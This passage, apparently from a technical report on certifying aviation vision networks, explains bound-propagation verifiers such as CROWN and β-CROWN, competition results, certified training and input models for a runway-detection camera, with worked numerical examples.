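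For any e below 0.25, the same steps give an interval bound of 0.3 − 6e and a linear bound of 0.3 − 2e. Above 0.25, h₂ also becomes unstable. The certified radius, the e at which the bound reaches zero, is 0.05 for intervals and 0.15 for linear bounds, or about 12 and 38 grey levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network and the picture are the same in both cases, so a certified radius depends partly on the verifier, and an applicant who reports one has to name the method used.

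Linear bounds are exact here because the one unstable unit has its worst case at one end of its range, where the upper line touches the ReLU. With many unstable units, the worst cases rarely coincide, and the errors add up from layer to layer.

In a deeper network, the verifier also needs l and u for units in later layers before it starts the backward pass, because each unit's upper line depends on them. In the example, l and u came from the interval rule, which is exact for a first layer. For later layers, the verifier can use interval limits, which are quick to compute, or it can treat each hidden unit as a temporary output and run a separate backward pass for it. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a presentation of Airbus's verification library, lists both options. Separate passes give tighter lines but take more computation. Li and colleagues put the computation for a network with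 d layers of w units at the order of dw² for intervals and dw³ for linear bounds.

DeepPoly is often named alongside CROWN. Both enclose each unit between two linear functions and substitute these bounds backwards to the input. Ducoffe equates the two, and Singh and colleagues list them as a single method. DeepPoly's developers came from abstract interpretation, the program analysis tradition that DO-333 recognises, while CROWN's came from machine learning. CROWN also handles activations other than the ReLU, such as the sigmoid, if the verifier can find a line above and a line below the function.

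Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. For h₃, the interval rule gives a lower bound of 0, while the lower line with α = 1 gives −0.2. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

### Optimising the slopes

The choice of α did not affect the margin's lower bound because h₃ had a negative weight, so the bound used its upper line. α does affect the upper bound, which matters for a box edge that must not move too far in either direction. Suppose y is the position of an edge and must stay below 0.4.

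For an upper bound on y, the term −h₃ takes the lower line. The substitution gives y ≤ 0.3 − α(x₁ − x₂), and x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −0.2, so y is at most 0.3 + 0.2α. The result depends on the slope:

| Slope α | Upper bound on y | Does it prove y < 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | No, by a hair |
| 0 | 0.3 | Yes |

Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, gives both lines the same slope, so it would use the middle row. The bound of 0.3 is the true maximum, which the network reaches whenever x₁ is no greater than x₂.

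With one unstable unit, it is easy to see that the slope α should be 0. A real network can have thousands of unstable units, and the best slope for one depends on the others. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps, as training does with weights, while keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers now call this method α-CROWN.

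Linear programming, a standard technique that finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints, can also bound the output. It can use both lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, at the same time, but with fixed limits l and u on the hidden units, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound. α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes that determine those limits. Tighter limits bring the upper and lower lines around each ReLU closer together, which tightens the final bound further. In the case that Xu and colleagues plot, α-CROWN soon gives a tighter bound than a linear program built on the original limits. They also found it one or two orders of magnitude faster, since it runs on graphics processors.

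Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser that stops early or settles on bad slopes can only make the bound looser, without producing a false proof. A certification engineer therefore does not have to trust the optimiser. A reviewer could take the final slopes and recompute the bounds once with a separate program.

### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bound is still negative after optimisation, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the set into parts and bounds each part separately. The original property holds if it holds in every part.

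One way is to divide the range of each pixel. In the original example, interval bounds failed at e = 0.1. Cutting each pixel's range into five equal pieces gives 25 small boxes, each with a radius of 0.02, and interval bounds then prove the property in all of them, with a lowest bound of 0.02. This is impractical for images, because halving the range of only 20 pixels produces more than a million boxes, and a runway image has 3.1 million values.

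Most verifiers for image networks therefore split on unstable ReLUs. Each split creates one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and in each case the ReLU becomes an exact linear function. To see a case where this is necessary, add a fourth unit h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the example and change the margin to

y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄ − 0.25.

At e = 0.1, both h₃ and h₄ are unstable, with sums between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 for h₃ and 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 for h₄. Together, these lines allow h₃ + h₄ to reach 0.3, although it never exceeds 0.2. The linear lower bound on the margin is therefore −0.05, while the true minimum is 0.05, so the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds.

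It then splits on h₃. If x₁ < x₂, h₃ is 0 and the bound rises to 0.05, which settles that case. If x₁ ≥ x₂, h₃ equals x₁ − x₂ and the bound is still −0.05, so the verifier splits this case again on h₄:

| Case | h₃ | h₄ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < x₂ | 0 | enclosed between lines | 0.05 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.05 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.05 |

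The three cases cover every picture in the set, and the margin is positive in each. If the verifier had stopped after the first split, the lower of its two bounds, −0.05, would still have been valid for the whole set, because further splitting tightens a bound but isn't needed to make it valid.

Xu and colleagues proved that this procedure can fail to reach an answer even after enough splits that no ReLU is left to approximate. The earlier requirement that y stay below 0.4 in the three-unit network shows why. To prove it, the verifier must show that 0.4 − y, which equals 0.1 + h₃, is positive. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, h₃ = x₁ − x₂. Plain bound propagation minimizes 0.1 + x₁ − x₂ over the whole box and gets −0.1, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, but that input violates the condition x₁ ≥ x₂. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier still has no answer. Xu and colleagues passed such cases to a linear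 programming solver, which respects the condition but is slow.

β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), builds the condition into the bound. It subtracts β(x₁ − x₂), where β is any number that is zero or greater. Within this case x₁ − x₂ is not negative, so the subtraction can only lower the expression, and a lower bound on the new expression is also a lower bound on the old one. The expression becomes 0.1 + (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂). With β = 1 the pixels drop out and the bound is 0.1 over the entire box, which proves the case. (Setting α to 0 proved this property without any split, but in larger networks slopes alone are often not enough.)

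A verifier uses one β for each split and optimises the βs together with the slopes. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a true bound.

The multipliers also expose cases that contain no pictures at all. In the four-unit network with e = 0.3, h₂ and h₄ are both unstable, and a verifier might consider the case where h₄ is active and h₂ inactive. That would require x₁ + x₂ to be at least 1 and below 0.5. Adding β times the sum inside h₂ and subtracting β times the sum inside h₄ contributes

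β(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0.5β.

The bound grows without limit as β grows. This is possible only if the case contains no inputs, so the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves any given property of a ReLU network or shows that the property is false.

Exact verification may take a very long time, because a network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when k is 300. Li and colleagues note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case. They also cite a proof that no fast approximation method can guarantee a certified radius within a fixed fraction of the true one, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

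In practice, verification problems range from easy to very hard. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties on each of three networks that classify small colour photographs. β-CROWN needed an average of 41 branches on the Deep network and about 208,000 on Base, where 3% of the properties were still undecided after an hour. A weaker rule for choosing which ReLU to split raised the Base average to about 510,000. So the number of unstable units alone does not predict the effort, and an applicant can't know in advance which images will get a definite answer.

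### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts on a property. The three-unit network gives an example of each, depending on e:

| e | True smallest margin | Interval bound | Linear bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.22 | Proved by both |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Unknown with intervals, proved with linear bounds |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 | Refuted, once the verifier finds a counterexample |

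"Proved" means that the margin is positive on the whole of S(x), for the network as a mathematical function. (Rounding in the verifier or on the aircraft's computer can undermine that, and needs its own treatment.)

"Refuted" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, a picture in S(x) for which the property fails. The negative bound in the last row is not enough to justify that verdict, but the linear formula is lowest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, so that picture is a natural one to try. The network gives it a margin of 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1, which makes it a counterexample. Anyone with the network can quickly check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a proof.

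The rules of the yearly competition for these tools reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or counterexample scored 10 points, an unknown result or timeout scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −150. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with split constraints, came first of the seven ranked tools.

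The heavy penalty discourages careless proofs, but if a tool wrongly reported a property as proved and no other tool found a counterexample, the organisers would have had no way to notice. A good competition record is therefore some evidence that a verifier is sound, but much less than an approval authority would need for a tool whose output replaces tests.

The verifier returns "unknown" in all other cases, either because the bound is negative and it has found no counterexample, or because time has run out. According to Li and colleagues, the network may not be robust at that image, or the method may be too loose to prove that it is. An "unknown" verdict does not show which explanation is correct, so it is not evidence of a fault.

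Wang and colleagues measured how often loose bounds cause certification to fail. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, plain linear bounds of the CROWN and DeepPoly type certified 15.8% of 1,000 test images, and β-CROWN certified 72.7%. The plain method therefore returned "unknown" for at least 569 images even though the property was true. A search for counterexamples set an upper limit of 73.2% on the share that could be certified, so β-CROWN left almost no images undecided. On a second digit reader, β-CROWN certified 69.9% against a limit of 84.2%, which left about 143 images undecided. On one network for colour photographs, the plain method already certified 24.1% against a limit of 24.8%.

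It would be just as wrong to treat "unknown" as "probably fine" because a search found no counterexample. Gowal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten eight for which a standard search, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, found no permitted change that altered the label. An exhaustive method then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

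For the runway detector, the applicant has to count an image with the verdict "unknown" as one for which the requirement is unproven. Leaving such images out of the total would make the results look better than they are. The applicant can rerun them with a tighter method or a longer time limit, since neither changes the claim. Reducing ε until the proof succeeds does change the claim, because the certificate then covers fewer variations of each image and may no longer cover the camera's noise.

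## Proving properties of camera-sized networks

Methods that settle a two-pixel example often return "unknown" on a real image network. The bounds loosen with larger permitted input changes, deeper networks and larger images.

### Why the bounds loosen

In the three-unit network, the interval bound on the margin was 0.3 − 6e and the true minimum was 0.3 − 2e, so the gap of 4e grew in proportion to the radius e. Linear bounds were exact there, but they also become looser at larger radii. If the input of an unstable ReLU ranges from −r to r, the upper line is too high by up to r/2, so doubling the range doubles the maximum error at that unit. A larger radius also makes more units unstable, because some ranges that were entirely above zero now extend below it.

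*Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) illustrates the effect of depth with a square of possible values that each layer turns by 45 degrees. The square stays the same size, but intervals can only describe an upright box, and the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. The next layer turns that whole box, so the width grows by √2 again, and after ten layers the box is 32 times as wide as the true square. This growth is known as the wrapping effect. Linear bound propagation avoids it for rotations, but each loss of precision at a ReLU widens the limits for the next layer, which loosens the lines there too.

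The runway image has about 3.1 million values, 1,024 times as many as the 32 by 32 colour photographs common in verification research. If the coefficients are of similar size, linear bound propagation subtracts about 1,000 times as much in its last step for the runway image. Part of this increase comes from a real weakness of the network, not looseness in the bound. A first layer with 64 filters at full resolution also grows from about 65,000 units on the small photograph to 67 million on the runway image, and any of them may be unstable.

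### Layers that are hard to bound

Convolutions and fully connected layers are weighted sums and need no approximation, but Ducoffe counts max-pooling, like the ReLU, among the trickier layers.

**Max-pooling** keeps the largest value in a small group, often four neighbours. The larger of two values a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so finding the largest of four takes three ReLUs. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the usual linear upper bound on the ReLU gives 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5 as the upper bound on their maximum, which is 0.5 too high whenever a and b are equal.

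The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that many detectors use for confidence scores. Splitting a ReLU at zero gives two exactly linear pieces, but every piece of a split sigmoid is still curved, so splitting reduces the linear approximation error without removing it.

**Attention**, the central operation of transformer networks, multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, and also involves exponentials and a division. If two factors are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but multiplying their intervals gives a lower bound of −1.

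Many detectors end with **box selection**. The network proposes hundreds of boxes, and a short program keeps the most confident one and discards others that overlap it. Suppose two candidates for the runway have confidences of 0.80 and 0.79, with left edges at pixels 400 and 412. If a small change to the image can reverse their order, the selected edge can jump by 12 pixels even though neither box has moved. A verifier has to allow for either box being selected, so it cannot prove a tolerance of 3 pixels.

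A benchmark in the yearly verification competition avoids this last step. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes 845 boxes. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. The best tool proved it in 66 of 72 cases. But the property concerns the raw proposals, so a proof does not establish which box the complete detector would select. The benchmark's description also mentions no tolerance in pixels.

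### Training a network to be provable

According to Durand, bounds are especially loose on networks trained without robustness in mind. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the loss. For a classifier with one rival label and margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the margin rises. Certified training replaces m with the interval lower bound on the margin, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

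In the three-unit network at a radius of 0.1, the margin is 0.3 for the original picture and 0.1 for the worst picture, and the interval bound on the margin is −0.3. The corresponding losses are 0.55, 0.64 and 0.85. Training reduces the loss computed from the interval bound, and it can do so without improving the margin for any picture. For all pictures in the set, h₁ − h₂ is exactly 0.5, so a network that drops both units and computes 0.3 − h₃ gives the same outputs. Its interval bound is 0.1, equal to the margin for the worst picture, and the loss computed from that bound falls from 0.85 to 0.64.

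The simplification makes the network less accurate on other pictures. The original network gives a completely black picture a margin of −0.2, and the simplified one gives it 0.3. The two units did nothing useful near the original picture, but they distinguished it from dark ones. Certified training tends to lose accuracy in the same way, because it favours networks that are simple enough to bound.

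At the full radius, the bounds of an untrained network are too wide to guide training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this. They raised the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data and minimised

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (interval loss),

with κ falling from 1 to 0 along the way. Later researchers shortened the schedule with better starting weights and an extra penalty term in the loss.

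In practice, training with tighter linear bounds gives worse networks than training with intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

Current methods mix interval bounds with adversarial training, in which a search program looks for a harmful change to each training image and the network trains on the result. A search can miss the worst change, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case, where the interval loss is an upper bound. Adversarial training keeps more accuracy but produces networks that are hard to certify. Kaulen and colleagues describe two ways of combining the approaches:

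- **SABR** finds a harmful picture and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises a weighted average of the two losses. In the example, equal weights would give (0.64 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.75.

Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial part with a comparison to a second network that has already had adversarial training. In their tests, matching that network's output scores gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

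The mixed losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst case. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a verifier analyses the trained network, regardless of which loss was used to train it.

### The price in accuracy

Ladner and colleagues report standard and certified accuracy for networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved the certificate. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

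| Largest change per value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 7 layers | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 grey levels | 7 layers, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 grey levels | 7 layers | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 grey levels | 7 layers, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Conventionally trained networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. Certified training for two grey levels therefore more than triples the error rate, and a network trained for eight levels mislabels over 40% of the images.

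At two levels, the wider network is right more often but has fewer proofs. If every undecided image were provable, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though its developer has less evidence of robustness.

Each of these results is a single point on a trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for training settings and found that most methods could do better than originally reported. SABR was generally stronger when standard accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was. They also found that recent progress was smaller than published comparisons suggested, especially at larger radii.

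Aircraft cameras operate far outside these conditions. Shrinking the 1,024-pixel runway image to 32 pixels would leave a runway 0.2 pixels wide at 6,000 m and about 4 pixels wide at 280 m, so the network needs nearly the full resolution. The radii are also small. A radius of two grey levels may cover some sensor noise, but a 10% change in exposure shifts a pixel of brightness 200 by 20 levels. One competition benchmark covers camera movement, but over distances such as 0.01 mm, which an aircraft at 70 m/s travels in about 0.14 microseconds.

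### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks in its main track, compared with the 16 that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. The 2026 benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each a network with a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant over two months, solved 92%, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved 79%. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

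The figure of 94% needs care. "Solved" includes counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in only 1,982 instances, or 59% of the total. Almost a third of all instances came from one benchmark on classifying sentences, whose networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer. The results for α,β-CROWN on larger image networks vary more:

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
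|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
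| Collins Aerospace (second track) | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 h | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The benchmark designers chose the images, so none of these shares is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100, they removed images for which plain CROWN could prove the property, and for the transformers, they also removed images for which a search found a counterexample. Another benchmark deliberately included hard cases from certifiably trained networks like those in the accuracy table, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60.

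The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are the smallest networks in the table, with two or three layers and about 60% standard accuracy, yet more than a third of their instances remained undecided at a radius of one grey level. VGG16 is by far the largest, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it. Some of those properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all pixels, so the result shows that robustness of a large conventional network can be proved for some sets of changes, but it does not provide a certified accuracy at a useful radius.

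Only the Collins Aerospace benchmark approaches the input size of the runway camera. Ladner and colleagues do not describe its task, and all six of its verdicts were counterexamples. A counterexample requires only one image that violates the property, which a tool can find even at that size. The competition therefore produced no proof for an image as large as the runway camera's.

One benchmark comes from aviation vision and tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, with 59 proofs. But the network they analysed has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network turns these inputs into an image, and the proof covers only images that this second network can generate. Collins Aerospace also contributed networks that predict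 the remaining life of aircraft parts from 400 to 800 sensor values, and seven tools solved all 62 of those instances, so proof is already practical for aviation networks with few inputs.

### Choosing a network for a landing function

A developer of the runway finder can choose a small or certifiably trained network, or a larger conventional one that makes fewer ordinary errors but has few or no useful certificates.

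The argument for the provable network starts with the most dangerous error, a false position that looks plausible. A certificate proves that no small change to a given test picture can make the box jump, which tests with random noise cannot prove. If most of the pictures without certificates show distant runways or low contrast, the developer can collect more such training images or narrow the ODD. Some of the lost accuracy may be tolerable if it consists of missed runways rather than wrong boxes, but a certifiably trained network can produce both.

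Certified training could also make an in-flight check possible. Interval bounds take little enough computation that the aircraft's computer could calculate how far the box might move under small changes to each new picture, and withhold the position if that distance is too large. The check would show only that the box is stable, because the computer has no correct box to compare it with.

The argument for the larger network is that it is more accurate on ordinary pictures. The camera takes about 800 pictures during an approach, at ten a second, and lower accuracy affects all of them. The worst combination of small changes hardly ever arises by chance, as the earlier sum over 3.1 million inputs showed. Unless someone tampers with the image, a certificate against every change of two grey levels therefore mostly rules out events that would not have happened anyway.

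The second argument seems stronger for a display that two pilots compare with the view outside. Neither network would be enough by itself to supply a position that steers the autopilot. If the provable network made errors as often as the CIFAR-10 networks, it would be unusable however many certificates it had, and the developer of the larger network could not rule out sudden jumps in its output. The loss of accuracy may be smaller for runways, which look more alike than the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, but the developer would have to measure it on runway images.

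Because the runway finder works in three stages, a developer could also compromise by using a large conventional network to find the runway and a certifiably trained one for the second stage, which marks the runway's corners in a cropped picture. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, close to the size of the TinyImageNet problems. The distant runway, 7 pixels wide, fits easily. The near one, 140 pixels wide, would have to shrink to less than half that width, but an error of a few pixels matters little at 280 m. The certificates would apply only when the first network supplies a crop that contains the runway, so the developer would still need other evidence for that network.

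## The input model: which changes to an image a certificate covers

The input model of a certificate is a mathematical description of the set of images the certificate covers, written S(x) in the earlier formulas. A verifier takes this set as given. If the camera delivers an image outside the set, the certificate provides no evidence about the network's output, even if a pilot would see no difference between that image and one inside the set. The developer therefore has to justify the input model as an engineering assumption, like any other assumption behind a proof under DO-333.

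The broadest input model lets every pixel take any value from black to white. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this fails. The team wanted to prove, for instance, that a driving network never suggests a sharp left turn where the road bends sharply right. Like "an image of a runway", "the road bends sharply right" is hard to define in pixel values. When the team allowed every pixel its full range, verification always produced counterexamples that experts rejected because they looked so unlike real pictures. Some had no texture at all. Developers therefore usually start from a real picture and describe how it may change.

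### Independent pixel noise

The simplest input model is the one from the earlier examples, in which each pixel value changes by itself:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ, with |nᵢ| ≤ ε.

These limits go straight into interval or linear bound propagation, and the developer can give each pixel its own ε at no extra cost.

The set excludes any change larger than ε, including harmless ones. Where bright concrete at level 200 meets grass at level 50, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes a pixel value by 150 levels, and no usable ε is that large. *Towards verifying robustness of neural networks against a family of semantic perturbations* (2021) treats such changes separately because they can be large when measured pixel by pixel, even though the content of the image stays the same.

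### Brightness and contrast

A change in exposure affects all pixels together. With a contrast factor a and a brightness shift b, the changed picture is

x′ᵢ = a·xᵢ + b.

Since the original image x is fixed, each new pixel is a linear function of a and b. The developer gives the network a new first layer, which takes only a and b as inputs and computes the new pixels. The verifier then analyses the extended network over the ranges of two inputs instead of 3.1 million.

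The three-unit network from the earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the margin is 0.3. If both shift by the same b, their sum is 1 + 2b and their difference stays at zero, so

y = (1 + 2b) − (0.5 + 2b) − 0 − 0.2 = 0.3.

This holds for every b from −0.25, where h₂ switches off, to 0.5, where both pixels are white. Independent noise above 0.15 can reverse the output. For the same network and picture, with changes of up to 0.2, the verdict is therefore "refuted" with independent noise and "proved" with a common shift, because only the input model differs.

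The bounding method has to preserve the link between the pixels. Linear bounds do this and give exactly 0.3. A verifier that first computes a separate range for each pixel treats the common shift as independent noise, and gives the earlier interval bound of 0.3 − 6r for shifts of up to r.

A certificate for noise doesn't cover large brightness changes. The network tolerates independent noise of 0.1, but darkening both pixels by 0.45 reduces its margin to −0.1, since the margin is 0.8 + 2b when the brightness change b is below −0.25.

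Brightness and contrast changes are usually easier to verify than pixel noise, according to *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025). One reason is that with only two parameters, it is practical to split the input range into pieces. But the two-parameter formula does not cover a cloud shadow across half the runway, or a camera with a nonlinear response to light. It also ignores saturation, so a 40% increase would take a pixel from 200 to 280, above the maximum of 255. A developer can add that limit with one more ReLU per pixel, because on the 0-to-1 scale min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z).

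The same kind of layer can scale one object in the picture. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa et al., 2026) analysed an airborne infrared wildfire detector from Elbit Systems by adding a fire pattern, scaled by a factor between 1 and 2, to a real background. The detector was required never to score a brighter fire lower than the original. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved the requirement in 1,134 cases and found counterexamples in the other 877 (44%), where some increase in brightness reduced the detector's confidence. A runway developer could test the contrast of the painted markings in the same way.

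### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The table of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio let the kernel vary with a strength z, from 0 for a sharp picture to 1 for full blur:

P = A·z + B,

where A and B are fixed tables. For a horizontal streak three pixels long, the weights are z/3, 1 − 2z/3 and z/3. If three neighbouring pixels have values 200, 200 and 50, the middle one becomes 200 − 50z. Every blurred pixel is a formula of this kind, so the added layer has z as its only input.

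An older method lets each pixel take any value between the lowest and highest in its neighbourhood, here 50 to 200. It covers far more kinds of blur but gives very loose bounds. Brückner and Lomuscio report that its certified accuracy on small classifiers was 0% to 30%, even with the smallest kernel, and that it proved none of the properties on the networks they tested. Their own method proved most of these properties for small kernels and mild blur.

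Some filters can be checked without bounds. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that averaging an image's pixels over squares of whole-number sizes can produce only a limited number of different pictures from a given image, so a developer can run the network on each one.

The one-parameter kernel is a simplification. At half strength, a five-pixel streak has a weight of 0.6 in the centre and 0.1 on each of the other four pixels. A real streak of half the length would have 0.4 in the centre and 0.3 on each adjacent pixel. Real blur also varies across the picture. *Reconstruction-Aware Distribution Matching for Inverse Problems with Unpaired Data* (2026) reproduces measurements of a Canon 24 mm lens that give a separate blur pattern for each cell of an 8 by 8 grid. *Blur2seq* (2025) maps similar variation for camera shake. A developer can give each part of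 the picture its own kernel and keep the single input z, since every pixel is still linear in z.

Many cameras also read the sensor row by row, so movement during the exposure shifts each row by a different amount. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) simulates this with row-dependent offsets. A single kernel applied to the whole image cannot reproduce them.

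### Rotation and shift

When the aircraft rolls, the image rotates about its centre. To compute each pixel of the rotated image, a program finds where that point was in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones (bilinear interpolation). For a sideways shift of s, up to one pixel, the value next to the runway edge is 200 − 150s, which is linear in s. For a rotation, the weights involve products of sines and cosines, so the pixel value follows a curve as the angle changes.

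Bound propagation needs straight lines. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that changes in pixel intensity supply them directly and geometric changes do not. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, construct them for each pixel:

1. Compute the pixel at several sample angles and fit a line just below those values.
2. Work out how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change with the angle.
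3. Lower the line far enough that the pixel cannot cross it between samples.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 50 grey levels per degree, and the program checks it at the middle of each 0.1° interval. No angle is more than 0.05° from a checked one, so lowering the line by 2.5 levels is enough to keep it below the pixel's value between checks. The program constructs a second line above the pixel's value in the same way. The pairs of lines form the added first layer, whose only input is the angle, and CROWN analyses the rest of the network.

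Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested their tool on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with rotations of up to 10° either way. The network classified 74% of the unrotated photographs correctly, and the tool certified 65%, taking 1.9 seconds per image. The older tool DeepG also certified 65% but took about 40 minutes per image, running on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. On the larger TinyImageNet photographs, with rotations of up to 5° and a network not trained for rotation, the new tool certified 18%.

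Certified training can also help with geometric changes. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier fast enough to use during training. Cohen and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network trained that way, both tools certified about 63% of images for rotations of up to 10°.

Image size makes the runway problem harder. A rotation of 1° moves the corner of a 32-pixel photograph by 0.4 pixels and the corner of the 1,024-pixel runway image by almost 13. To keep the lines equally close, the verifier would need to divide the rotation range into pieces about 32 times narrower. An image is certified only if the verifier proves every piece, so the share of certified images falls as the number of pieces grows. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) used 200 pieces to cover rotations of up to 40° either way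 on handwritten digits. The verifier proved 82% of the pieces, but it proved every piece for only 15% of the images.

Rotating a stored image also only approximates rotating a camera. Interpolation softens edges that a real camera would record afresh, and the stored image has no data for the areas that come into view at the corners. Cohen and colleagues have so far treated only classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step towards applying their work to runways.

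### Several changes at once

These changes occur together in flight, and a separate certificate for each doesn't cover the combination. In the three-unit network, darkening both pixels by 0.35 leaves a margin of 0.1, and so does independent noise of up to 0.1. With both changes, both pixels can fall to 0.05, where the margin is −0.1.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* reports the same effect on real networks. When its tool combined blur with independent noise, it found substantially more failures in networks that earlier methods had rated highly robust. To define the combined set, a developer only has to add nᵢ to the output of the extra layer, but doing so brings back the 3.1 million free inputs.

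### Camera position through a perspective model

When an aircraft moves sideways, near parts of the runway shift more in the image than far parts, so the developer needs a formula that relates the aircraft's position to each point in the image, rather than a single shift of the whole image. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the runway camera, f is about 887. If the aircraft is on the centreline of a 45 m wide runway, the right edge 3,000 m ahead appears 6.7 pixels right of centre. If the aircraft drifts 10 m to the left, that edge appears 9.6 pixels right of centre.

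Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, model such a camera as a ReLU network. Its images are 16 by 16 pixels and show the runway as two white lines on a black background. A ReLU network can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot perform the division by Z. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, so that the division takes place outside the network.

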